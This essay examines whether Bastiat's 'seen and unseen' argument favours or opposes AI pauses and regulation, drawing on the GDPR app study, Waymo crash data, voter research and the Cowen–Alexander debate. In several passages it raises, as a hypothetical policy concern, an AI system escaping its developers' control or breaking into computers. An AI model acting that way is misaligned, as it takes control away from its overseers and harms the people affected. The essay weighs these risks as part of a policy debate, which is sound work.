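# Bastiat's "seen and unseen" as an argument against AI pauses and regulation

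## What Bastiat argued in 1850

In July 1850 Frédéric Bastiat, a French economist and member of the National Assembly, published a pamphlet arguing that anyone who judges a law must count its unseen effects as well as its seen ones. Critics of AI restrictions now use this argument to point to cures, products and growth that restrictions would prevent without anyone noticing the loss. Their opponents answer that a catastrophe that a restriction prevents is also unseen, so the same method can favour restriction.

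Bastiat called the immediate, visible effect of an act or law "the seen." "The unseen" covers later effects and those that would have happened if the act or law had not prevented them. Later economists described such lost alternatives with the term "opportunity cost," which means the value of the best alternative a person gives up by choosing something. If a town spends its budget on a bridge, the opportunity cost is the school it would otherwise have built.

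The modern dispute also involves the precautionary principle, the rule that a government may restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. Strong versions forbid the activity until its promoters have proved it safe. An AI pause is a temporary or indefinite halt to developing AI systems above some level of capability. Two proposals made three and a half years apart show how much pauses can differ.

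The earlier is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research would continue, as would the use of products already on the market. The pause was therefore fairly narrow, but the standard behind it was much more demanding. The institute wanted powerful systems developed "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", which is a strong precautionary rule. The R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*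 replied the following week that a halt might delay or forfeit medical advances.

The second proposal is stricter. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses a broader definition that covers any AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems permanently, with prison terms of up to 20 years. It would also pause advanced AI development, with no fixed end date, until a new federal department is running and has set its rules. After that,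 developers would have to submit plans before they build and get approval before they release.

The bill has not become law. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI, and he spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, had already objected that more capable systems are the ones that could speed up such breakthroughs (ITIF, 2026). Both sides want the cures, but they disagree partly about which systems the cures depend on.

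### The broken window

Bastiat had spent years campaigning for free trade. On the Assembly's finance committee, he had also heard colleagues defend ministers' banquets by arguing that they gave people work, and the pamphlet attacks that kind of reasoning. According to the notes in an annotated online translation, *What is Seen and What is Not Seen*, he wrote the pamphlet three times, because he lost the first manuscript while moving house and burned the second for being too serious.

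Bastiat opens by claiming that in economic life an act, a habit or a law sets off a series of effects. The first appears together with its cause, and the rest come later; "we are lucky if we foresee them" (*Economic Sophisms and “What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen”*, 2016). He says a bad economist considers only the visible effect, while a good one also considers the effects that have to be foreseen. He adds that the early and late effects "almost always" pull in opposite directions, so the bad economist takes a small benefit now and a large loss later, while the good economist risks a small loss now for a large benefit later. He supports the "almost always" with little more than some remarks on debauchery and laziness, but the examples that follow don't depend on it.

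Bastiat then says that people learn about delayed effects through experience or foresight. Learning from experience is effective but brutal, as when someone learns that fire burns by getting burned. Foresight is gentler, and he wants it to replace experience as far as possible. The pamphlet is meant to give readers practice in working out effects they would otherwise have to suffer. The passage doesn't limit foresight to lost benefits. If anything, Bastiat has harm in mind, because his examples are pleasant habits with bad results.

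In the famous first example, the son of Jacques Bonhomme, the French everyman, breaks a window pane. Onlookers console the father by saying that accidents keep industry going, and ask what would become of glaziers if nobody broke windows. Bastiat grants that the glazier earns six francs for the repair. But Jacques would have spent those six francs on something else, perhaps on replacing his worn-out shoes.

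| | The window breaks | The window stays whole |
|---|---|---|
| Glazier receives | 6 francs | nothing |
| Shoemaker receives | nothing | 6 francs |
| Jacques ends up with | a window | a window and a pair of shoes |

Trade as a whole takes in six francs either way, so the accident has done nothing for industry in general, but Jacques is worse off by a pair of shoes. Bastiat concludes that since Jacques is a member of society, society has lost the value of the window. The onlookers went wrong by counting only the owner and the glazier. They overlooked the shoemaker because the sale he lost never took place.

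Some writers of the period actually held the view that Bastiat was mocking. He teases the Vicomte de Saint-Chamans, a protectionist, for calculating what industry would gain from the burning of Paris. The modern editors point out that Bastiat misremembered the example. Saint-Chamans was writing about the Great Fire of London in 1666, which he estimated was a net gain to the nation of about a million pounds.

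In a later chapter, Bastiat applies the same reasoning to a legal prohibition, which is closer to a dispute about regulation. Belgian iron sells in France at ten francs per hundred kilograms. A French ironmaster, whom Bastiat calls M. Prohibant, persuades the legislators to ban it and raises his own price to fifteen. He gains five francs, and he can truthfully tell the legislators that he will hire more men and place more orders. But Jacques, who used to buy iron and a book for fifteen francs, now spends the whole sum on iron. The bookseller loses five francs in sales and Jacques loses the book, so the ban causes two losses and one gain. Bastiat concludes that the ironmaster's reasoning was incomplete rather than false.

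### What Bastiat was willing to pay for

Bastiat did not oppose every public expense. He begins the chapter on demobilising soldiers, which comes straight after the one on the broken window, by conceding that security is the greatest good a nation can have. He has "nothing to say" against using a hundred thousand men and spending a hundred million francs if security requires it.

He then imagines a deputy who proposes to discharge that many soldiers (about a quarter of the French army in 1849) and return the money to taxpayers. An opponent might reply that France needs the men because without them factions would tear the country apart or foreigners would invade. Bastiat finds no economic error in that reply, whether or not it is correct. He attacks the argument that the army must stay because it feeds the soldiers and gives business to the garrison towns and to the merchants who supply wine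 and clothing. Anyone who argues this way is counting the cost of security as a benefit.

To show where the loss lies, Bastiat reduces the case to one man and a thousand francs. Recruiters take the man from his village, tax collectors take the money, and both go to the garrison at Metz. Metz gains a customer, but the village loses a labourer and the thousand francs that would have paid him. The money circulates as before, but the man spends three hundred days drilling instead of digging and ploughing. Bastiat counts this as a loss only if the country could have been safe without him.

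The chapter on taxes makes the same exception for civilian services. When Jacques pays a hundred sous (five francs) to an official who does something useful for him, the transaction is no different from buying shoes. Bastiat asks whoever wants a new public office to prove that it is worth its cost, without counting the benefit to the official's family and suppliers. In the chapter on Algeria, he names services he thinks Jacques would pay for without complaint: the gendarme, the paved road, the magistrate and the soldier on the frontier. He even accepts temporary public works in a hard winter. In the older translation, Econlib's *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen*, he compares them to insurance, saying they create no additional work but move it, at a loss, from ordinary times to bad ones.

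So the method does not rule out regulation in advance. If we use it to judge a body that licenses AI systems, the inspectors' salaries count against the body, and so does whatever developers and users have to go without. Any safety that the inspectors can be shown to provide counts in its favor.

### Machines

People who oppose AI limits meant to protect jobs tend to cite a different chapter, the one on machines. Bastiat wrote it to answer the complaint that every new machine takes away workers' livelihoods. In his example, Jacques has two francs, which he pays to two workers. He then rigs up some ropes and weights that halve the labour, so he gets the same result from one worker, dismisses the other, and keeps a franc.

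The worker's dismissal is seen, but the franc Jacques saves on his wages is unseen. Bastiat argues that Jacques will use this franc, and that it will pay the unemployed man to make something that nobody could afford before. In his account, the two francs still pay two workers, and the country has a new product as well as the old one.

The inventor does not keep the gain for long. Competitors copy the device and force the price down by a franc, so the buyers now have that franc to spend instead of him. They do not have to spend it on more of the same product. If every man in a country already wears a hat and a machine halves the price of hats, perhaps nobody buys a second one, but the money saved goes to food or furniture and pays wages in those trades. Bastiat had watched newspaper subscriptions fall from 80 francs to 48, and was confident that subscribers spent the 32 francs they saved on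 something.

The whole chapter depends on Bastiat's confidence that the saving "is always spent". He says in the chapter on credit that all the capital in a country is invested, and he defends the idea at length in the chapter on thrift. There a prudent man named Ariste puts aside ten thousand francs a year from an income of fifty thousand. He buys land or bonds, or leaves the money with a banker, and the seller or the borrower spends it, so Bastiat concludes that to save is to spend.

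Bastiat's assumption that the franc saved by a machine will be spent or lent, and so employ labor elsewhere, is usually roughly right. It fails when frightened people hold on to cash or banks cannot find borrowers they trust, as happens in a slump. The franc then sits idle and the worker stays unemployed. Bastiat doesn't say how long the dismissed man will wait for a new job, or ask whether he can do it or what it will pay. AI also makes it less certain that the saved franc will be used to hire a person. If a machine can do the new task more cheaply too, the country still gets the additional product, but nobody may earn a wage for making it. The chapter is therefore much better at refuting the idea that machines destroy purchasing power than at showing that displaced workers will find jobs. It also has no bearing on limits meant for safety.

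### Arithmetic and forecast

Bastiat uses one phrase for two rather different things without distinguishing them. The difference matters a good deal when people apply his argument to cases other than the broken window.

In the window story hardly anyone has to predict anything. Jacques has six francs and gives them to the glazier, so he cannot give them to the shoemaker too. It makes no difference whether he would have bought shoes or a book, and the loss is known to the franc. (The shoemaker's share of the story does assume that Jacques would have spent the money. Jacques's own loss does not. Had he left the coins in a drawer, he would still have them.)

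The loss from a forgone invention is not a fixed sum. Someone who says that a pause will deprive the world of a cancer drug has to estimate whether the halted system would have found the drug, how soon, and whether researchers with weaker tools will find it anyway. Predicting that a pause will avert a disaster likewise requires estimating whether a laboratory would have built the dangerous system, whether its operators would have lost control, and whether anything else would have stopped it in time. Either estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, or be about something that was never going to happen.

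An AI rule will usually have both certain and speculative unseen costs. A company cannot spend the money for compulsory audits on engineers, just as Bastiat's shopkeeper cannot spend the six francs for his new window on shoes. The medicines those engineers might have helped to discover are a forecast. Bastiat gives a good reason to count them, but they are not certain in the way the loss of the six francs is, and neither are the disasters a rule might avert.

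His treatment of the army suggests that he had some sense of this. He was sure about the hundred million francs, because taxpayers cannot spend what the state has taken from them. He offered no opinion on the argument that an enemy would invade once the soldiers had gone home, writing that it "may be true or false".

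## The case that AI restrictions have large hidden costs

Critics of AI restrictions argue that lawmakers restrict too much because nobody can name the customers a blocked AI product would have helped, whereas Bastiat could name everyone who lost by the broken window. A lawmaker can point to what a rule protects people from, such as a medical chatbot that inspectors tested and found dangerous. Patients whom a better chatbot would have helped don't complain, because they never learn that it was on its way. A lawmaker may therefore lose an election for letting a harmful product through, but will probably never hear about blocking a useful one.

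That conclusion also requires that nobody speaks up for the missing products, which is only partly true for AI. Large AI companies know what they were planning to sell, and they can hire lobbyists. But the customers and the founders of companies that never got started are silent.

Several writers who make this argument name Bastiat. *Bastiat and What is Not Seen in Tech Policy* (2025), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, uses examples from older disputes, none of them about AI. One is a Federal Communications Commission rule that, from 1949, required broadcasters to present both sides of controversial issues. Viewers got more balanced coverage when a station took up such an issue, but stations increasingly avoided these issues, and the Commission dropped the rule in 1987. The essay also criticises a $42.5 billion broadband programme whose 2021 rules favoured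 fibre-optic cable, shortly before satellite service became a much cheaper option.

The essay's best example concerns net neutrality, the principle that broadband companies may not favour some online services over others. In 2014 the phone company Sprint wanted to sell a cheap plan with unlimited calls, texts and one social media app, but gave up the idea when critics objected. The lost product was easy to identify because Sprint had already designed it and similar plans were thriving abroad, so looking at countries without a rule can sometimes reveal what the rule prevents elsewhere.

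The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* applies Bastiat to AI. It defends "permissionless innovation", the technology-policy writer Adam Thierer's term for allowing new technology by default and dealing with harms as they appear. It warns that rules against hypothetical harms will hold back people as well as products: a scientist drops a project, a founder picks a safer business, and children settle for less ambitious careers. Nobody will ever know what they would have made, so a reader can't tell whether the loss is huge or trivial, and the article offers no estimate. It also leaves open which rules might be necessary.

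Students For Liberty's *Unplugging the Sun*, a third text that names Bastiat, is about jobs and mostly repeats his reasoning about machines. It concedes that chatbots have taken entry-level work from young people in the country of Georgia, but recommends helping them find new work rather than slowing the technology down.

### Lost learning and lost growth

Thierer reasons the same way without naming Bastiat. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he argues that precaution does harm mainly by preventing innovation, and borrows the astronomer Martin Rees's phrase "the hidden cost of saying no". He explains that companies improve a product and lower its cost by putting it into use and finding out what is wrong with it, so a rule that forbids the first attempt also keeps them from learning from it.

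Some of that lost knowledge is about safety. Thierer points out that a rule written in advance can target harms that never occur and miss harms that only experience reveals. This is a good argument about ordinary software faults, because a company can withdraw the product and repair it.

Thierer would reserve the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" or a direct threat to life. He accepts precaution as the right default for autonomous weapons, and thinks some police uses of algorithmic profiling may qualify too. Because his list uses "or", a catastrophic harm would seem to qualify even if it were unlikely. Yet he also says that critics must prove a risk by weighing costs and benefits, and that a hypothesis isn't enough. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any given time, could meet the first standard but not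 the second. Losing control of such a system could be catastrophic and irreversible, but nobody can prove beforehand that it will happen.

By September 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories had signed a letter in favour of pacing frontier development, and the heads of many major laboratories had asked for government help to slow parts of it. In City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*, Thierer still criticises moratoria, compulsory "kill switches" and drug-style licensing. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that planners can never know enough to direct a whole society. Thierer sees the same conceit in attempts to guarantee AI "alignment", which means that AI systems act on human goals and values. He asks whose values these would be, and warns that alignment can become a pretext for political control.

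This argument is separate from the one about hidden costs, because it would apply even if a restriction prevented no useful products. It is strongest against a government that wants to decide what chatbots may tell people, and seems much weaker against a rule requiring a laboratory to be able to stop its own system from breaking into other people's computers.

Other critics of regulation divide its opportunity cost into short-run and long-run parts. The short-run part is what the government spends on running a rule, plus the output that companies give up to comply. The long-run part is the projects and products that never appear. This long-run loss could be especially large for AI because so many industries can use it. If a manufacturer needs approval each time it alters a model or gives it a new task, the delay affects the factory as well as the software company.

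Pause advocates often describe themselves as supporters of technology who make a single exception for AI. Some opponents of a pause reply that this exception will keep growing. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would make the economy grow at least ten times as fast. AI would then be behind nearly all new technology and gains in living standards, so halting it would mean halting progress in general, much as halting electricity in 1880 would have held back most later inventions.

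The estimated cost of halting AI depends heavily on how much growth AI is forecast to bring. To use invented numbers, suppose that the economy grows by 2% a year and AI supplies a tenth of that. Halting AI then lowers annual growth by 0.2 percentage points. If AI instead raises growth from 2% to 20%, the economy becomes about six times as large in ten years, compared with about a fifth larger without AI.

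Some opponents of AI regulation do not expect anything like the second case. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said on a Cato Institute podcast that even the biggest technological changes of the past have not brought growth of 10 or 15% a year, though he would be delighted if AI did.

The cost also depends on what a pause stops. The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would have left existing products in use, and companies could have kept introducing them into offices and factories for years. The economy would lose only the growth that depends on more powerful systems. That loss could still be large, particularly if governments enforced the pause by limiting the supply of AI chips, because training robots also takes a lot of computing power. The growth argument is therefore strongest against a permanent ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose, and fairly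 weak against a six-month halt.

### The dispute over "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 a short public statement divided economists who normally agree about markets. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, had signed it by its release on 13 July. The statement says AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It mentions large-scale job losses as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand these changes and to build institutions that "steer" AI toward benefiting society.

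The signatories were an unusual mixture. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson on the right. Alex Tabarrok, Cowen's free-market colleague at George Mason University, also signed. The text includes no call for a pause or a licence, and its vagueness probably helped attract such a mixture, as Axios also observed.

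Critics objected mostly to the word "steer". The free-market economist David Henderson, in *This is something*, accepted the statement's predictions but thought that steering sounded a lot like government control. He was disappointed that Cowen had signed, and more disappointed that Tabarrok had. Andrew McAfee of MIT also thought the word implied state direction. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he recalled the 2023 call for a pause and wondered how many of its signatories still thought it a good idea. The economics writer Noah Smith objected that the statement named no concrete actions. His reply, *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, takes its title from the same joke about politicians that Henderson had used.

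Cochrane's objections were the most developed. He argued that economists who want a regulation should identify a market failure, show that the rule would correct it, and consider how the regulator might fail. He thought the signatories had done none of this. He predicted that officials with the power to approve chatbots would use it to censor them, and that established companies would welcome approval rules because such rules keep out competitors. He named nuclear power and genetically modified food, including vitamin-enriched rice for children in poor countries, as benefits lost to vague fears, but gave no figures for either loss.

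He advised waiting. Societies made aviation safe by fixing problems as they arose, and he thinks they can do the same with AI. He said AI was visible everywhere except in the productivity and employment statistics. American unemployment was 4.1%. Basharzad (2026) took up the point in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, an article for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education (FEE). Basharzad noted that the statement qualifies its predictions with "could", and argued that governments should do nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm.

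These statistics also weaken the case for hidden costs. If AI has barely changed measured productivity, the gains that a restriction would prevent are still mostly a forecast, as are the job losses. Cochrane remarked that economists are terrible at understanding completely new technologies, which is a reason to be cautious about estimates of lost benefits too.

Anton Korinek, one of the statement's organisers and an economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic, replied that anyone who waits for certainty will act too late, because AI may give societies only a few years to adapt, while steam, electricity and computers gave them decades. He and Cochrane disagree about how much time there will be between the first clear signs of harm and the point where a response no longer helps. For job losses, Cochrane's position looks reasonable, because governments can follow employment month by month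 and support people who lose work. But Cochrane also said that he worries much more about unknown dangers than about jobs, and he responded to that worry by again comparing AI to aviation, where accidents happen one aircraft at a time.

### What happened to apps after the GDPR

Researchers have tried to measure the products that one technology law prevented. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricted what companies could do with personal data and made app developers spend time and money on compliance. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019, checking each quarter which were available and how much people used them.

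They discovered new apps through Google's lists of similar apps, often months after launch, so a simple count would have shown a false decline towards the end of the period. To avoid this, they compared each quarter's new apps with those from earlier quarters at the same age. They estimated that the logarithm of entry changed by −0.639 after the law took effect. Since e^−0.639 is about 0.53, entry fell by about 47%.

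| New apps after the GDPR | Change |
|---|---|
| All new apps | −47.2% |
| New apps that reached 10,000 installations | −43.7% |
| New apps that reached 100,000 installations | −40.0% |
| New apps' usage relative to the number of Android users | −45.3% |

App launches and usage fell by almost the same proportion, which suggests that developers couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed. If they could, higher costs would have discouraged mainly the weak apps, and usage would have fallen much less than launches. Before the law, developers launched about 200,000 apps each quarter, and roughly 5% of them reached 100,000 installations within a year. A 40% fall in launches means roughly 4,000 fewer popular apps every quarter, though nobody can identify the missing ones.

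About a third of existing apps also disappeared around the time the law took effect, but these had accounted for only 3.3% of usage on average. These visible exits therefore did little harm, and most of the estimated loss came from apps that never launched. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, fell by 32% in the long run. They used a model of how people choose between apps and assumed that the missing apps were a random selection.

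Researchers disagree about how much of this the GDPR caused. Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, in a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), attributed much of the disappearance to Google. Google had announced a minimum technical standard for apps in December 2017, and then removed outdated apps on a larger scale than ever before. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps on one day the following March, well before the law took effect, while the total in Apple's store hardly changed that spring. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies, but thought the changes came too early or too late to explain the disappearances.

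The reply is less damaging to the figure for new apps, because launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. But the fall began in both stores before May 2018. Janßen and colleagues think developers were preparing for the law, though a market that was filling up could show a similar fall. They also could not find a region unaffected by the law to use as a comparison. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside the EU.

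Their survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. That is a real effect, even though it doesn't establish that the law halved the number of new apps. (The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the losses.)

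The 32% also leaves out much of the law's intended benefit, because the model doesn't put a separate value on privacy. The share of new apps that asked for at least one privacy-sensitive permission fell from about 50% to 44%, though this partly continued an earlier trend. The study therefore doesn't show whether the GDPR's benefits outweighed its harms.

For AI, the study is most relevant to the many small companies that build products on top of other people's models. Like app developers, these companies are numerous, often short of money, and unable to predict which product will succeed. Compliance costs that discourage such a company are a minor expense for a laboratory that spends billions on a single system. A pause on frontier training differs because it forbids the activity outright and applies to only a few developers. The study can't be used to estimate what those developers would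 have built.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars allow a more direct estimate, because people can compare them with human drivers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, calculates that over 271 million miles its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). That implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,025 for human drivers. The company compares its cars with people driving in the same areas over the same period, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

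Waymo has an interest in the result, but an independent study also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

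On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the incidents behind the decision. Three cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and a driver filmed another trying to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incident and that its cars hit nothing. It then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, its second freeway halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

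This is a strong example for critics of regulation. Millions of people can watch the video, but no video can show that a passenger would have avoided a crash by taking a Waymo. Waymo's figures imply about three fewer injury crashes for every million miles that a robotaxi drives in place of a person. If that rate held on freeways, the ban would cause more injuries when passengers switched to human drivers.

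The 82% figure may not hold on freeways. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' warning that Waymo's safety data come only from urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. Driving into a freeway work zone is also a specific fault, and a good average doesn't cancel it. California might reasonably keep the cars on city streets, where they have a long record, until Waymo fixes the problem. Whether the ban saves lives or leads to more deaths depends on the freeway crash rate and on how passengers travel instead, and the 82% figure doesn't measure either.

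The Waymo case shows that restricting an AI system can lead to more injuries, and that one alarming video can draw more attention than hundreds of crashes that never happened. But it supports permissionless innovation less than it first appears to, because Waymo built its record through closed-course trials, phased testing on public roads and, in California, a state permit that officials can change.

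Applying the case to frontier AI is harder still. Researchers can compare a self-driving car's crashes per mile with a human driver's, but they have no similar measure for a system that designs drugs or writes most of a company's software, let alone one that might escape its developers' control. When a Waymo makes a mistake, the damage stays on one stretch of road. The company can correct the software before the next trip, and the state can narrow the permit. Thierer's argument for trial and error assumes that people can recover from failures, so he makes an exception for irreversible ones.

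## The reply that averted catastrophes are also unseen

Supporters of AI restrictions can accept Bastiat's method and apply it to disasters. The benefits of today's AI products are easy to see. People use them every day, companies report the revenue, and anyone who loses access will complain. But if a rule stops a laboratory from building a system that would have escaped its control, the averted disaster leaves no deaths, news reports or date for anyone to point to. In Bastiat's terms, the products are the seen and the averted disaster is the unseen. A lawmaker who consults only satisfied users makes the same mistake as the onlookers in Bastiat's parable of the broken window, who consider only the visible effects.

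Bastiat's text somewhat supports this reply. He illustrated the need for foresight with pleasant habits that have bad results, and he did not object to paying for security that a country really needed.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, make versions of this reply about AI without mentioning Bastiat. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, draws on Bastiat to make a similar argument, though not about AI. Taleb writes that Bastiat inspired libertarians by attacking the usual arguments for the benefits of government, but that his ideas apply "to both the Right and the Left".

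### The legislator nobody thanks

In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Taleb imagines a legislator who passes a law, effective 10 September 2001, requiring bulletproof cockpit doors that stay locked throughout every flight. The doors cost the struggling airlines a lot of money and make life harder for their crews, but they prevent the next day's attacks. Nobody puts up a statue to the legislator, voters may well throw him out for wasting money, and he retires believing he achieved nothing. Taleb contrasts him with people who won recognition after the real attacks, such as the chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, who received a huge bonus after reopening the exchange on television.

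Taleb's example is persuasive because readers know what happened on 11 September. In the legislator's world the attacks never happened, so neither he nor his voters can tell him apart from a colleague who made the airlines pay for protection against a plot that never existed. Taleb therefore gives a good reason not to treat a quiet decade as proof that a rule was pointless, but a quiet decade doesn't show that the rule worked either. Likewise, a government that paused AI for ten years and saw no catastrophe couldn't tell whether the pause had prevented one.

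### How voters treat prevention

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for evidence of this ingratitude in American elections. They compared federal spending and disaster damage in more than 3,000 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, adjusting for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. They separately estimate that, nationally, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and hurricane planning, had no detectable effect on the vote.

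Yet preparedness was a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that raising spending on it by 1%, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the following election cycle by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million, which is $7.37 saved per dollar spent. Including later years, and allowing for interest and for defences wearing out, they estimate a saving of about $15 per dollar. These estimates are imprecise, and given the standard error, the one-cycle saving could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average, so the next project funded would probably save less.

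It is less clear that voters ignored preparedness because they couldn't see what it prevented. They rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals. Collective relief, such as clearing debris from a town, won no votes even though it is visible, so perhaps people just like receiving money. Healy and Malhotra do suggest that voters can't observe how bad a flood would have been without the defences, but they have better evidence for the role of direct payments. A later survey experiment, *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found the public as interested in preparedness as in relief, so politicians may be underestimating voters' interest in it.

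The spending totals that Healy and Malhotra collected also show what happened after a disaster that everyone saw.

| Federal spending per person in the three years before the election (2008 dollars) | 1988 | 2000 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief | $5.00 | $34.50 | $68.18 |
| Preparedness, without firefighting grants | $1.41 | $1.59 | $0.53 |
| Preparedness, with firefighting grants | $1.41 | $1.75 | $3.55 |

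Most of the new firefighting money in the last column was a response to the September 11 attacks. Total preparedness spending doubled, while the part meant for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes fell by two-thirds. If governments treat AI the same way, they will probably do too little about a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, as supporters of regulation argue, and might do too much after the first bad accident, as opponents argue.

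Healy and Malhotra could estimate the dollar value of averted damage because storms and floods repeatedly strike thousands of counties, some better prepared than others. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that escape human control, so estimates of that risk have to rely on theory, analogy and small incidents.

### Does ignorance favour going ahead?

Tyler Cowen, the economist who later signed the "We Must Act Now" statement, argued in 2023 that such estimates are worthless. He wrote that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil-fuel era foresaw what it would change, and that nobody can foresee what AI will change. He thought people were still right to go ahead with fire. He also thought that long chains of argument about doom create an illusion of predictability. Destroying is easier than creating, he argued, so a person imagining the future from scratch will find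 "boom!" much easier to describe than a society that works. Cowen considered extinction a distant possibility, like every other future, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

Alexander answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to go from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but few people would find that reassuring.

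He then looks for what might connect Cowen's premise to his conclusion. One candidate is a low base rate, since no invention has yet killed humanity. Alexander replies that one could instead count the times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, and get a base rate near 100%. That comparison is rather loose, because *Homo habilis* did not design *Homo erectus*, but he offers it only to show how much the base rate depends on which cases are counted. Another candidate is that extinction is just one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. Alexander answers that anyone can lower that figure by inventing more outcomes, such as aliens who have come to give away gingerbread. The last candidate is that an unproven danger counts as zero. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence of spread between humans, when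 nobody had yet studied the question.

He is right that Cowen's conclusion doesn't follow from ignorance alone. But his post gives no argument for his estimate of a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction. He also recommends assigning a 50% probability to any statement about which we know nothing, which is hard to reconcile with his own objection to counting outcomes. "The aliens will kill us", "the aliens want uranium" and "the aliens are missionaries" can't all have a 50% chance if only one can be true.

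Cowen's premise is also a problem for critics of regulation. If nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of AI, then nobody can predict that a pause will deprive the world of a cancer drug. His case then rests on the good record of past technologies, which is real evidence, although people can disagree about whether AI belongs with them. His remark about "boom!" seems to me the strongest part of his case, because it suggests that catastrophes may be missing from the records but very easy to imagine.

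### Failed prophecies and tiny probabilities

In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Ronald Bailey (2023), the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, collects examples of such imagined catastrophes. Bertrand Russell put the odds against humanity surviving the twentieth century at about three to one. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, and the head of the Smithsonian Institution expected three-quarters of animal species to be extinct by 2000. Bailey concludes that people are terrible at foresight, especially about apocalypses, and that developers should learn by trial and error.

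These men were famous and their warnings were highly visible, which weakens the claim that the public overlooks disasters. But Bailey lists only failed predictions. Someone else could list warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos. A correct prediction of extinction could never appear on either list, because nobody would be left to record it. Russell gave humanity one chance in four of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence that he was wrong. Some prophecies may have failed because people acted on them. New varieties of wheat and rice deserve much of the credit for averting the predicted famines, which is a point in favour of innovation. Bailey's list is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of doom, but it doesn't show how likely an AI catastrophe is.

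James Broughel, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, worries that even a very remote danger can justify almost any expense if it is big enough. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, for example, amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel proposes to avoid it by asking for evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed rule would solve it. Like Thierer, he makes an exception for harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, where he thinks strict oversight can make sense. His example is software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

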